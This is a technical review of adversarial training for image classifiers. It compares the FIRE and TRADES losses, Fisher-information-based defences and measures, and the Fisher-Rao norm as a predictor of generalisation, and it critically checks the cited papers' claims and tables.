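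| 0.9 → 0.1 | 1.72 | 1.76 | 0.556 | 0.800 |
| 0.99 → 0.01 | 3.76 | 4.50 | 0.273 | 0.980 |
| 0.9999 → 0.0001 | 4.81 | 9.21 | 0.031 | 1.000 |

The KL and Fisher-Rao penalties are nearly equal until the attack flips a confident prediction, but their gradients start to differ at smaller changes. KL's gradient is largest for the most confident flips. The Fisher-Rao gradient is slightly larger than KL's for moderate changes and close to zero for extreme ones. A few badly flipped images therefore can't dominate a FIRE training step, which may help if they are the hard images that a network can only memorise, but FIRE does little to correct the predictions on those images.

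For unlikely classes, the Fisher-Rao penalty is smaller than KL and larger than squared error. A class whose probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds about 0.016 to half the squared Fisher-Rao distance, roughly a third of what it adds to KL.

The weights λ and β are hard to compare. Since d² is about twice KL for small changes, the λ = 12 that Picot and colleagues used corresponds to β = 24. This penalises all but the most extreme changes more heavily than the usual β = 6, so it should reduce clean accuracy more. Yet Picot and colleagues chose 12 because it gave about the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as TRADES. A fair comparison has to vary both weights and compare the full curves of clean against robust accuracy.

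### The Gaussian experiment

Picot and colleagues drew such curves for a problem small enough to solve exactly. It has two equally common classes in two dimensions, with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The classifier is logistic regression with weights θ and no constant term, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.1. The accuracies are

$$\text{clean} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{robust} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right),$$

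where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying θ by a positive constant changes neither accuracy, so a single angle describes every possible classifier.

The angle with the highest clean accuracy gives 78.4% clean and 18.3% robust accuracy. The angle with the highest robust accuracy gives 60.8% and 30.9%. The Pareto-optimal classifiers, for which no other angle is at least as good on both measures and better on one, lie between these two. Picot and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 examples per class, with TRADES and with FIRE, at many values of the weight. The TRADES solutions covered most of the Pareto-optimal points but missed a segment, including the point with the highest average of clean and robust accuracy. The FIRE solutions covered all the Pareto-optimal points.

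This supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. In its introduction, the paper claims to prove that FIRE reaches every Pareto-optimal point in this model, but the evidence is a numerical run on one randomly drawn μ and Σ, and the conclusion leaves the explanation to future work. The theorem in that part of the paper bounds robust error for a given clean error, whatever loss was used to train the classifier.

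The problem is also unlike image classification at 8/255, where adversarially trained networks keep far more than chance accuracy under attack. Here μ is only 0.048 long, so the attacker can move the centre of one class past the centre of the other. Robust accuracy is below 50% at every angle, and the best average of clean and robust accuracy is about 49% by the formulas. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50% on both, but logistic regression without a constant term can't represent it. With so large an attack budget, noise even helps robustness. The most robust classifier relies mainly on the first coordinate, whose variance is five times that of the second.

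The same comparison on CIFAR-10 is more relevant. Picot and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with the KL and FIRE losses at weights from 0 to 50, averaging two runs per setting. The two trade-off curves were much alike below 80% clean accuracy. Above 80%, FIRE had up to one percentage point more clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. KL reached the highest robust accuracy, 44.21% with 78.69% clean accuracy, compared with 43.57% and 81.23% for FIRE. This is some evidence that FIRE gives a slightly better trade-off in the region that matters most, though a gap of a point or less is small for two runs.

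A further test casts doubt on geometry as the reason for FIRE's advantage in the Gaussian problem. The squared Hellinger distance, another standard measure of the gap between distributions, equals 2(1 − cos(d/2)), where d is the Fisher-Rao distance. It rises with d, so the two distances rank all changes in prediction identically. Yet the Hellinger penalty reached only about half of the Pareto-optimal points. FIRE's advantage there came from the exact shape of its penalty and how it interacts with the optimiser, not simply from a better notion of which predictions are far apart.

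### Fisher information with respect to the input

For very small perturbations, the choice between KL and the Fisher-Rao distance makes no difference. Expanding the logarithms in the KL divergence around x gives a first-order term $\sum_k p_k \nabla_x\log p_k$, which is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term vanishes, and the second-order term leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta, \qquad F(x) = \sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x\log p_k\,(\nabla_x\log p_k)^\top.$$

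The matrix F(x) is the Fisher information with respect to the image, not the network's weights. In this limit d² is δᵀF(x)δ, so FIRE with weight λ is equivalent to TRADES with β = 2λ. *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) analyses a family of such penalties, including KL, assuming that perturbations typically change the outputs only a little. Where that holds, the choice of divergence should matter little once the penalty's weight is adjusted to match, but a successful attack often changes the output a lot.

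*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) uses the approximation to construct an attack. Among perturbations δ of a fixed ℓ2 length, δᵀF(x)δ is largest when δ points along the eigenvector of F(x) with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.) A step of length ε in this direction changes the prediction by a KL divergence of about ½ε²λ_max. A step in the opposite direction gives the same estimate, so the attack picks whichever of the two raises the loss.

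For a CIFAR-10 image, F(x) has 3,072 rows and columns but at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, because a ten-class prediction can change in only nine independent ways. Zhao and colleagues find the leading eigenvector without writing out the matrix. They start from a random direction and repeatedly multiply it by F(x), which requires only the gradients for the ten classes. This took 0.28 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.49 seconds for a full decomposition. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses F(x) to choose the direction of the training perturbations.

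A small λ_max doesn't always mean a robust network. With two classes, F(x) is p(1 − p) times the outer product of the gradient of h with itself, so

$$\lambda_{\max} = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x h\|_2^2 .$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. For an image with h = 2, p is 0.88. Multiplying all of the network's logits by 10 changes no decision, but it reduces p(1 − p) from 0.105 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The squared gradient grows by a factor of only 100, so λ_max becomes about 500,000 times smaller. F(x) therefore fails to reveal the weakness of an overconfident network, as does PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

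### Suppressing the largest eigenvalue

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, set out to add λ_max to the training loss and so avoid the expense of training on attacked images. Since they had no explicit formula for λ_max and the matrix was too large, they simplified it in two steps. They first wrote F(x) as JᵀGJ, where J contains the rate at which each output probability responds to each input value and G is a K × K matrix that depends on the probabilities alone, and they kept only G. They then replaced the largest eigenvalue of G with the sum of all its eigenvalues, which is at least as large. The resulting loss is

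$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \mu\sum_k \frac{1}{p_k}.$$

The first step discards J, the only term that captures how the network responds to the input. Without it, the penalty only discourages confidence. For ten classes and μ = 0.02, a value Shen and colleagues used on handwritten digits, the loss on a single image is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 31% and each of the others about 7.6%. The penalty also works against its original purpose, because as a prediction nears certainty, λ_max tends to shrink while Σ1/p_k grows without limit. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to label smoothing, which trains a network towards less than full confidence, but consider their method better founded because it follows from a derivation.

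On MNIST, their network kept 98.8% clean accuracy. At an ℓ2 budget of 6, which is very large for these images, the one-step spectral attack of Zhao and colleagues fooled it on fewer than 10% of images, while other one-step attacks fooled it on more than 60%. Standard attacks needed perturbations 1.3 to 1.8 times as large to fool it as to fool the undefended network.

### Partial isometry

Shi-Garrier and colleagues kept J and started from a condition for robustness. Let r be the Fisher-Rao distance from the clean prediction to the nearest prediction with a different top class. If no perturbation of length ε can move the prediction by more than r, the attack fails. For small changes, this requires

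$$\lambda_{\max}\big(F(x)\big) \;\le\; \frac{r^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

They then imposed a stronger condition, that all K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues equal r²/ε². A network that meets it stretches every direction that affects its output by the same factor, so up to scale it is a partial isometry (a map that preserves distances in some directions). Their penalty measures how far the network is from meeting this condition at each training image, and training uses no attacked images.

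The approximations invalidate the guarantee. The condition holds only for small changes, and the method replaces r with the distance from the prediction to the uniform prediction, which is never smaller than r and usually larger. If the predicted probability is 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of nine others, r is 1.30 and the replacement is 1.89, so the target for the eigenvalues is about twice as high as the condition allows.

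Shi-Garrier and colleagues compared their method with that of Shen and colleagues and with adversarial training. The table gives accuracies in percent. The MNIST columns use AutoAttack and are averaged over ten runs. The last column uses images that PGD generated against a different, undefended network of the same design, which is a much weaker test than a white-box attack.

| Defence | MNIST, clean | MNIST, ℓ2 attack | MNIST, ℓ∞ attack | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, transferred PGD, 8/255 |
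|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.01 | 35.70 | 10.38 | 92.93 | 0.47 |
| Eigenvalue suppression | 98.84 | 1.68 | 0.03 | 89.98 | 4.05 |
| Partial isometry | 96.51 | 43.38 | 22.15 | 76.86 | 39.68 |
| Adversarial training | 98.98 | 73.34 | 95.43 | 80.78 | 66.61 |

The paper lists the MNIST budgets as 0.15 for ℓ2 and 1.5 for ℓ∞. The two values are probably swapped, since an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5 would exceed the range of pixel values.

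Under AutoAttack, eigenvalue suppression made the network far less robust than it was with no defence. Its earlier success against weaker attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Partial isometry gave some protection, but adversarial training did better in every column of the table, including clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, partial isometry lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and adversarial training by 12.

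Weak attacks also overstate the robustness gained from partial isometry regularisation. Under 40-step PGD on MNIST, the regularised network still classified half the images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, whereas the adversarially trained network fell to half at 0.325. Under AutoAttack, probably at a budget of 0.15, the regularised network classified only 22% correctly, so PGD must have missed most of the adversarial examples.

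*Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness* tests a related penalty that encourages isometry but doesn't use F(x). Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.8% without the penalty, rose to 86.8% at a weight of 0.01, and fell to 79.3% at a weight of 1 and 25.4% at 10. Robustness to FGSM, the only attack in that comparison, improved as the weight grew.

### Ranking architectures by F(x)

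Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, use λ_max to measure robustness without running an attack. They compute it for each of 500 test images and report the average of λ_max, where lower is better, and the average of 1/λ_max, where higher is better. They also derive upper bounds on λ_max from a network's architecture by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. These bounds suggest that three convolutional networks, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ResNet18, are increasingly robust in that order, and that the transformer ViT-B-16 is more robust than all three.

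The table gives their measurements on CIFAR-10 for networks adversarially trained with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. Attack success is the percentage of correctly classified images that the attack makes the network misclassify.

| Network | Average λ_max | Average 1/λ_max | CW success | PGD-20 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
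| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55 | 94.81 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97 | 89.19 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39 | 96.97 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29 | 55.95 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the theoretical order as largely consistent with the measurements. It matches them for DenseNet121 on three of the four measures, but VGG16, which it ranks second least robust, is the most robust on all four. The two summaries of λ_max also rank ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 in opposite orders. The average of 1/λ_max depends heavily on the few images with the smallest λ_max, and confident predictions make λ_max tiny, so VGG16's average of 97,685.6 may reflect confidence as much as stability. In another set of their CIFAR-10 measurements, VGG16 has an average 1/λ_max of 1.04, the lowest of the four networks.

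The high correlations in the paper, 0.80 to 0.90 by Pearson's measure and 0.82 to 0.95 by rank, are between 1/λ_max and a robustness measure based on the network's Lipschitz constant, compared image by image. The experiments estimate that constant from the gradient at the image, and F(x) is built from the same gradients, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. The only evidence relating λ_max to attack success is the order of a handful of networks. Across the four in the table, the rank correlation between average λ_max and attack success is 0.8 for CW and 0.4 for PGD, but four networks are too few to make either figure reliable.

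The measure also relies on the small-perturbation formula at budgets where attacks succeed. Zhang, Li and colleagues checked the formula at 8/255 and found errors below 0.1% of λ_max on CIFAR-10. But the errors should be compared with the KL divergence that the formula is supposed to predict, which can be much smaller or larger than λ_max, so the check doesn't establish that the formula works for perturbations that flip a prediction. They also didn't use AutoAttack, and they leave testing the measure on the networks in RobustBench, whose robust accuracies are already known, to future work.

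## The view that network complexity is the cause, and the Fisher-Rao norm as its measure

FIRE and the penalties based on F(x) act on how a network's predictions respond to changes in the image. The loss of clean accuracy may also depend on the network's complexity. A decision boundary that keeps clear of every attacked image may have to bend more than one that only separates the clean images, so a network that is large enough for ordinary training can be too small for adversarial training. But a more complex network can also fit its training images in ways that fail on new ones. Testing either idea requires a measure of complexity, and the Fisher-Rao norm is one candidate.

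### Why robust boundaries need larger networks

Suppose each image consists of two numbers and the ℓ∞ budget is 1. There are two cats, at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and a dog at (5, −1.5). The horizontal line at height −1 classifies all three correctly, but no straight line does so under attack. The attacker can move the cats down to (0, −1) and (10, −1), and any line with both of these points on the cat side also has their midpoint, (5, −1), on the cat side. The attacker can move the dog to that midpoint. A curve that dips below the cats and rises above the dog can classify every attacked input correctly, because the dog is 5 units from each cat in ℓ∞ distance and the attacker can reduce that distance by at most 2.

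Mądry and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. On MNIST, small convolutional networks classified clean digits accurately after standard training, but after PGD-AT they predicted the same digit for every image. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. PGD-AT lowered the narrow network's clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4%. Widening the layers reduced this loss from 13.3 points to 7.9 and raised robust accuracy under PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%. Much larger networks have since raised both accuracies further.

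*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves that limited capacity can cause a trade-off. It constructs problems in which a simple classifier has high clean accuracy and resists random noise, but every simple classifier fails under ℓ∞ attacks. Robust classifiers exist for these problems, but they are more complex, in some cases exponentially so. Among the simple classifiers, greater robustness means lower clean accuracy. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the data cause the trade-off for every classifier, whereas here a larger network would avoid it. The proof does not establish that classifying photographs is a problem of this kind.

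### Rademacher complexity and the failure of parameter counts

Lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation for wide networks. Yin and Ruan's PGD-AT network fitted almost all of the clean training images, so it had room for the training set and made its errors on new images. Statistical learning theory relates such gaps to the variety of functions that training can choose from, and Rademacher complexity measures this variety by how well the functions can fit random labels. Give each of N inputs a random label $s_i$ of +1 or −1, find the function in the set F that matches the labels best, and average the score over all labellings:

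$$R_N(F) = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\,f(x_i)\Big]$$

Suppose F contains only two functions, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1. With two inputs, the random labels agree half the time, and one of the functions then scores 1. When the labels differ, both functions score 0, so the Rademacher complexity is 0.5. With 100 inputs it is about 0.08, because random labels usually split almost evenly. A set of functions that can match any labelling has a Rademacher complexity of 1 for any number of inputs.

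For two classes, a standard theorem guarantees with high probability that every function in F satisfies

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{share of training examples with } y f(x)\le\alpha \;+\; \frac{C}{\alpha}R_N(F) \;+\; \text{a term that shrinks with } N,$$

where α is a margin chosen in advance and C is a constant. If $R_N(F)$ is small, a function that fits the training set with a clear margin also does well on new inputs. But large networks can fit randomly labelled training sets perfectly, so the set of all functions they can compute has a complexity of about 1, and the theorem says nothing useful. A useful guarantee needs a smaller set, such as the networks whose weights are small by some measure.

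The number of parameters is the simplest measure of complexity, but it predicts generalisation badly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values per setting. They stopped training when the cross-entropy on the training set reached 0.01, so the networks fitted the training images about equally well. They then ranked the networks by each of more than 40 measures and compared each ranking with the ranking by generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. They report the agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

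For networks that differed only in depth, τ was −0.909 for the number of parameters, as the deeper networks had more parameters and nearly always had smaller generalisation gaps. Guarantees based on parameter counts are also far too loose. The one Jiang and colleagues derived multiplies its complexity term by 4,000, which is still a factor of about 18 after dividing by √N for 50,000 training images, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

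### A closed form for the Fisher-Rao norm

Calculating the squared Fisher-Rao norm from its definition, $\mathbb{E}[(\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell)^2]$, requires the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. Liang and colleagues showed that it can be calculated from the logits and labels alone.

Their proof covers networks that alternate layers of weights with an activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks have no biases, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Let L be the number of weight layers. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive constant c multiplies the network's output f by c, because the ReLU of cz is c times the ReLU of z. The rate of change of the output with respect to c, at c = 1, is therefore f itself. By the chain rule, this rate is also the sum over the layer's weights of each weight times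 the gradient of f. Every layer contributes f in this way, so for the whole network

$$\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x) = L\,f(x).$$

For example, the network $f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ with $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$ and $x = 1$ outputs 6. The gradient of the output is 3 with respect to $w_1$ and 2 with respect to $w_2$. Each weight times its gradient is therefore 6, and the two products sum to 12, which is twice the output.

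In a classifier the identity holds for each logit $z_k$. The loss depends on the weights only through the logits, which gives

$$\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell = \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}\,(\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta z_k) = L\sum_k z_k\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}.$$

For cross-entropy, the derivative $\partial\ell/\partial z_k$ is $p_k$ for a wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. Squaring and averaging then gives

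$$\|\theta\|_{\mathrm{fr}}^2 = L^2\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k p_k z_k - z_y\Big)^2\Big].$$

Liang and colleagues use L for the number of hidden layers, which is one fewer than L in this report, so their formula has (L + 1)² where this one has L².

The term in the inner brackets is the average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the logit of the correct class. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits (3, 1, 0). The probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the weighted average is 2.646. If class 1 is correct, the term is 2.646 − 3 = −0.354, and its square is 0.126. If class 3 is correct, the term is 2.646 and its square is 7.00. This mistake adds as much to the norm as 56 of the correct predictions.

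Doubling the logits to (6, 2, 0) changes the term from −0.354 to −0.086 if class 1 is correct, and from 2.646 to 5.914 if class 3 is correct. For a network that classifies every image correctly, the norm therefore shrinks towards zero as the weights and logits grow. With cross-entropy, the Fisher-Rao norm depends more on mistakes and low-confidence predictions than on the size of the weights.

The value also depends on which labels are used in the average. Liang and colleagues call the version with the actual labels the empirical Fisher-Rao norm. In the other version, each label is drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. For the logits (3, 1, 0), averaging the three squared terms with weights 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 gives 0.71. This average is the variance of the logits under the predicted probabilities, so it can be computed without the actual labels.

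### Invariance and the comparison with other norms

If two networks have the same number of layers and compute the same function, they have the same Fisher-Rao norm, even if their weights differ. Common measures of weight size lack this property. In the one-unit network above, changing $w_1$ from 2 to 20 and $w_2$ from 3 to 0.3 leaves the output unchanged but raises the sum of the squared weights from 13 to about 400.

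The same rescaling undermines measures of flatness, which is how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Some researchers expect flat solutions to generalise well, but rescaling can make the loss curve arbitrarily sharply without changing any prediction. When the labels follow the network's own probabilities, the squared Fisher-Rao norm equals the curvature of the loss along the weight vector, under some regularity conditions. Liang and colleagues therefore present it as a measure of flatness that rescaling can't change.

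They also proved that the Fisher-Rao norm, divided by L, is never larger than the spectral, group or path norm of the same network, once those norms include a factor for the size of the inputs. The proof is for a network with one output and the absolute loss |f − y|, whose derivative is +1 or −1. The closed form then reduces to

$$\frac{1}{L}\,\|\theta\|_{\mathrm{fr}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^2\big]},$$

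which is the typical size of the output. The other norms limit how large the weights could make the output. The spectral norm takes the greatest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and multiplies these factors across the layers. Since a ReLU never lengthens a vector, the output can't exceed the length of the input times this product. The group norm replaces the stretching factors with a measure of the weights entering each unit, and a similar argument applies layer by layer.

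The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from an input to the output and adds up the absolute values of the products, so it ignores cancellation between routes. If two hidden units receive the same input with a weight of 1 and feed the output with weights of 5 and −5, the output is always zero and so is the Fisher-Rao norm, but the path norm is 10.

The Fisher-Rao norm is worse than the other norms for proving guarantees because it is smaller. A limit on the spectral norm also limits the Fisher-Rao norm, but the reverse isn't true. The set of networks with a small Fisher-Rao norm therefore contains more functions than the set with a small spectral norm, and its Rademacher complexity is at least as high.

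### What the theorems guarantee

Liang and colleagues proved a clean bound for deep linear networks, which have several weight layers but no activation functions. If the input has p values, the set of such networks with one output and $\|\theta\|_{\mathrm{fr}} \le L\gamma$ satisfies

$$R_N \;\le\; \gamma\sqrt{p/N}.$$

For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values and 50,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.25γ. The bound doesn't grow with width or depth, which Liang and colleagues consider an important strength. But a deep linear network only computes v·x, where v is the product of its weight matrices, so extra layers and units add no new functions. The theorem is in effect about linear functions whose typical output is at most γ.

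For ReLU networks, they found it hard to bound the complexity directly and split it into two parts. With γ = 1, their result is

$$R_N \;\le\; \sup_{f\in F_{\mathrm{fr}}}\;\inf_{g\in F_{\sigma}}\;\|f-g\|_\infty \;+\; \frac{\text{logarithmic factors}}{\sqrt N},$$

where $F_{\mathrm{fr}}$ is the set of networks whose typical output is at most 1 and $F_\sigma$ is a smaller set with a limited spectral norm. The first term is an approximation error. It takes the network in the larger set that the smaller set imitates worst, and records the greatest difference between that network's output and its closest imitation on any input. Liang and colleagues give no bound on this term, and more data don't reduce it.

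For large networks the approximation error can't be small. A ReLU network big enough to memorise random labels can output the required +1 or −1 on every training input. If its outputs on other inputs are no larger in magnitude, its typical output is at most 1, so it belongs to $F_{\mathrm{fr}}$. The Rademacher complexity of $F_{\mathrm{fr}}$ is then at least 1, and once N is large enough to make the second term small, the approximation error must account for nearly all of it. A limit on the Fisher-Rao norm alone therefore gives no generalisation guarantee for networks this large, whose generalisation most needs explaining.

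### Width, depth and random labels

The evidence for the norm as a practical measure is experimental. Liang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss and no regularisation. With two hidden layers, the Fisher-Rao norm stayed about the same or fell as the layers became wider, and the empirical version fell together with the generalisation error. With 500 units per layer, the norm grew roughly in proportion to the depth L, so dividing by L gave a nearly constant value.

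They also trained networks with 200 to 1,000 units per layer after replacing a share of the training and test labels with random ones. The empirical norm seemed to track the generalisation gap as the share of random labels changed. The table compares networks trained on the original labels with networks trained on completely random ones. The optimiser was natural gradient descent, which uses Fisher information to scale its steps.

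| Measure | Original labels | Random labels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 136.67 | 205.56 | 50% |
| Fisher-Rao norm, actual labels | 22.68 | 35.98 | 59% |
| Fisher-Rao norm, labels drawn from the model | 1.61 | 2.12 | 32% |

The empirical Fisher-Rao norm separates the two cases only slightly better than the spectral norm, and the version without actual labels separates them less well.

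A more serious problem is that Liang and colleagues estimated the norm by averaging over a test set. The empirical version uses the test labels, and misclassified images contribute far more to it than correctly classified ones. A network trained on random labels misclassifies about 90% of randomly labelled test images, so its empirical norm is almost bound to be high. The norm may therefore track the generalisation gap largely because it already includes the test errors.

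### Tests on thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues required that a complexity measure not use held-out data, and they calculated the Fisher-Rao norm on the training images. They also warned against the kinds of evidence that Liang and colleagues had used. Random labels change the dataset artificially, and if only the width varies, width could cause the changes in both the measure and the generalisation gap.

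The table gives their values of τ, where higher is better. Each of the first seven rows compares networks that differ only in the named setting. Sharpness here depends on how far the weights can move, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%.

| Setting that varies | Parameters | Fisher-Rao norm | Path norm | Spectral bound | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.000 | 0.396 | 0.252 | −0.262 | 0.570 |
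| Dropout | 0.000 | 0.147 | 0.270 | −0.762 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.049 | −0.665 | 0.762 |
| Depth | −0.909 | −0.553 | 0.934 | −0.908 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.153 | −0.131 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | 0.000 | 0.551 | 0.338 | −0.073 | 0.741 |
| Width | −0.171 | 0.177 | 0.178 | −0.240 | 0.269 |
| Average of the seven | −0.154 | 0.154 | 0.311 | −0.434 | 0.516 |
| All networks together | −0.175 | 0.078 | 0.373 | −0.537 | 0.484 |

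Across all the networks, the Fisher-Rao norm predicted the generalisation gap hardly better than chance and much worse than the path norm. The difference comes from depth, because deeper networks had smaller gaps but the factor L makes their Fisher-Rao norm larger. Averaged over the other six settings, τ is 0.27 for the Fisher-Rao norm and 0.21 for the path norm.

An error may have exaggerated the norm's failure on depth. The formula that Jiang and colleagues print multiplies $(\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell)^2$ by the square of the depth plus one, although the dot product already contains a factor of L. If their code does the same, depth counts twice. They also list variants of the norm based on the logits. In averages over five runs, these variants had a τ of −0.09 for depth, compared with −0.53 for the main version, and identical values for the other six settings, as expected if the versions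 differed only by a factor that depends on depth. The average over the seven settings was 0.23 for the variants, 0.16 for the main version and 0.30 for the path norm, so the correction narrows the path norm's lead without removing it.

The norm did worse in other conditions. On SVHN, the seven-setting average was 0.02 for the Fisher-Rao norm and 0.29 for the path norm. When training on CIFAR-10 stopped earlier, at a cross-entropy of 0.1, the averages were −0.02 and 0.35. Jiang and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information a ranking by each measure gives about the ranking by gap when up to two of the settings are known. In the least favourable case, the Fisher-Rao norm scored 0.0013, the path norm 0.024 and a random measure 0.0001.

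All of these were fairly small convolutional networks, trained in the ordinary way without data augmentation. The results therefore don't rule out that the norm predicts better after adversarial training, when misclassified training images are much more common.

### Later audits of generalisation measures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*) objected that averages like those in the table hide failures. They trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and examined 24 measures, including the path norm but not the Fisher-Rao norm. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one setting, with ten random seeds each. For every measure, there was at least one pair of configurations for which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

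Some of their findings weaken the earlier results. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths, only 328 showed a difference in generalisation large enough to distinguish from noise. Staying flat as width grows, as the Fisher-Rao norm did for Liang and colleagues, is therefore a rather easy test of a measure. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did. The path norm's large advantage on depth may thus depend on which networks are compared.

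Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a norm can predict errors without causing them. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier changes none of its decisions, so the size of its weights doesn't affect its error rate. But training a support vector machine finds the smallest weights that classify every training example with a margin of 1, and these weights must be larger when the classes lie closer together. Their size can therefore predict the error rate well, even though rescaling them after training doesn't change that rate. If the Fisher-Rao norm works in this way, a penalty that lowers it needn't improve generalisation. Jiang and colleagues point out that adding such a penalty isn't a clean test of the measure either, because the penalty can make optimisation harder, and training may already keep the measure low without it.

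An audit from October 2025 casts doubt on the path norm as well. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST and made minor changes to the training. With small training sets, the path norm was roughly 100,000 with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, near 0.1 with the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, and back above 100,000 after they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth. The test error barely changed. Their audit covers margins, PAC-Bayes bounds, parameter counts, and spectral, Frobenius and path norms, but not the Fisher-Rao norm.

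One of Zhang and Louis's tests uses a training schedule that enormously increases the weights while leaving the network's function identical at every step. The Fisher-Rao norm would pass this test because it depends only on the logits, which don't change. It would probably do worse in their test of what happens after a network has fitted its training set. They suggest that the logits keep growing at that stage, faster with Adam than with gradient descent, and the size of the logits strongly affects the norm.

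### Networks with normalisation layers

The closed form doesn't strictly apply to most of the networks used in adversarial training. Zhang and Louis restate the known result that if scaling all of a network's weights by a common factor leaves its output unchanged, the sum of each weight times the loss gradient with respect to it is zero. The same reasoning applies to a single layer followed by batch normalisation. The normalisation removes any constant multiplying the layer's weights, so the layer contributes zero to the sum instead of f. Skip connections in residual networks also break the identity, because they add a block's input to its output, and scaling a layer inside the block then scales only part of the result.

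For a deep network with normalisation after nearly every layer, the factor L² in the closed form is therefore much too large. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by folding each normalisation layer into the convolution before it. The factor doesn't affect comparisons between networks of the same architecture, since they all share it. The rest of the closed form is the average of $(\sum_k p_kz_k - z_y)^2$, which depends on the logits and labels, not directly on the weights.

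## How LOAT turns the Fisher-Rao norm into a regulariser

For a fixed architecture, the Fisher-Rao norm depends only on a network's logits and the labels. Yin and Ruan built Logit-Oriented Adversarial Training (LOAT) on this property. They argue that the data, the training objective and the architecture all affect clean accuracy through model complexity, which could therefore explain the whole drop in accuracy. They bound the norm by differences between logits, then use those differences to bound Rademacher complexity. From this they derive a penalty that can be added to the loss in any form of adversarial training.

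The theory covers only fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with ReLU activations and no biases. Yin and Ruan want to explain the loss gap, which is the lowest clean cross-entropy on new images among adversarially trained networks minus the lowest among ordinarily trained ones.

### Bounding the norm by logit gaps

In the closed form, the norm divided by the number of weight layers L is the root mean square, over images, of

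$$t = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,(z_k - z_y).$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes sum to $1-p_y$, so |t| is at most $1-p_y$ times the largest gap between the correct logit and any other. Yin and Ruan drop the factor $1-p_y$, which never exceeds 1, and obtain

$$|t| \;\le\; m, \qquad m = \max_{k\neq y}|z_k - z_y| .$$

For a correct prediction, m is the distance from the top logit to the lowest one. The usual margin is the distance to the runner-up, which is smaller. With logits (3, 1, 0) and class 1 correct, m is 3 and the margin is 2.

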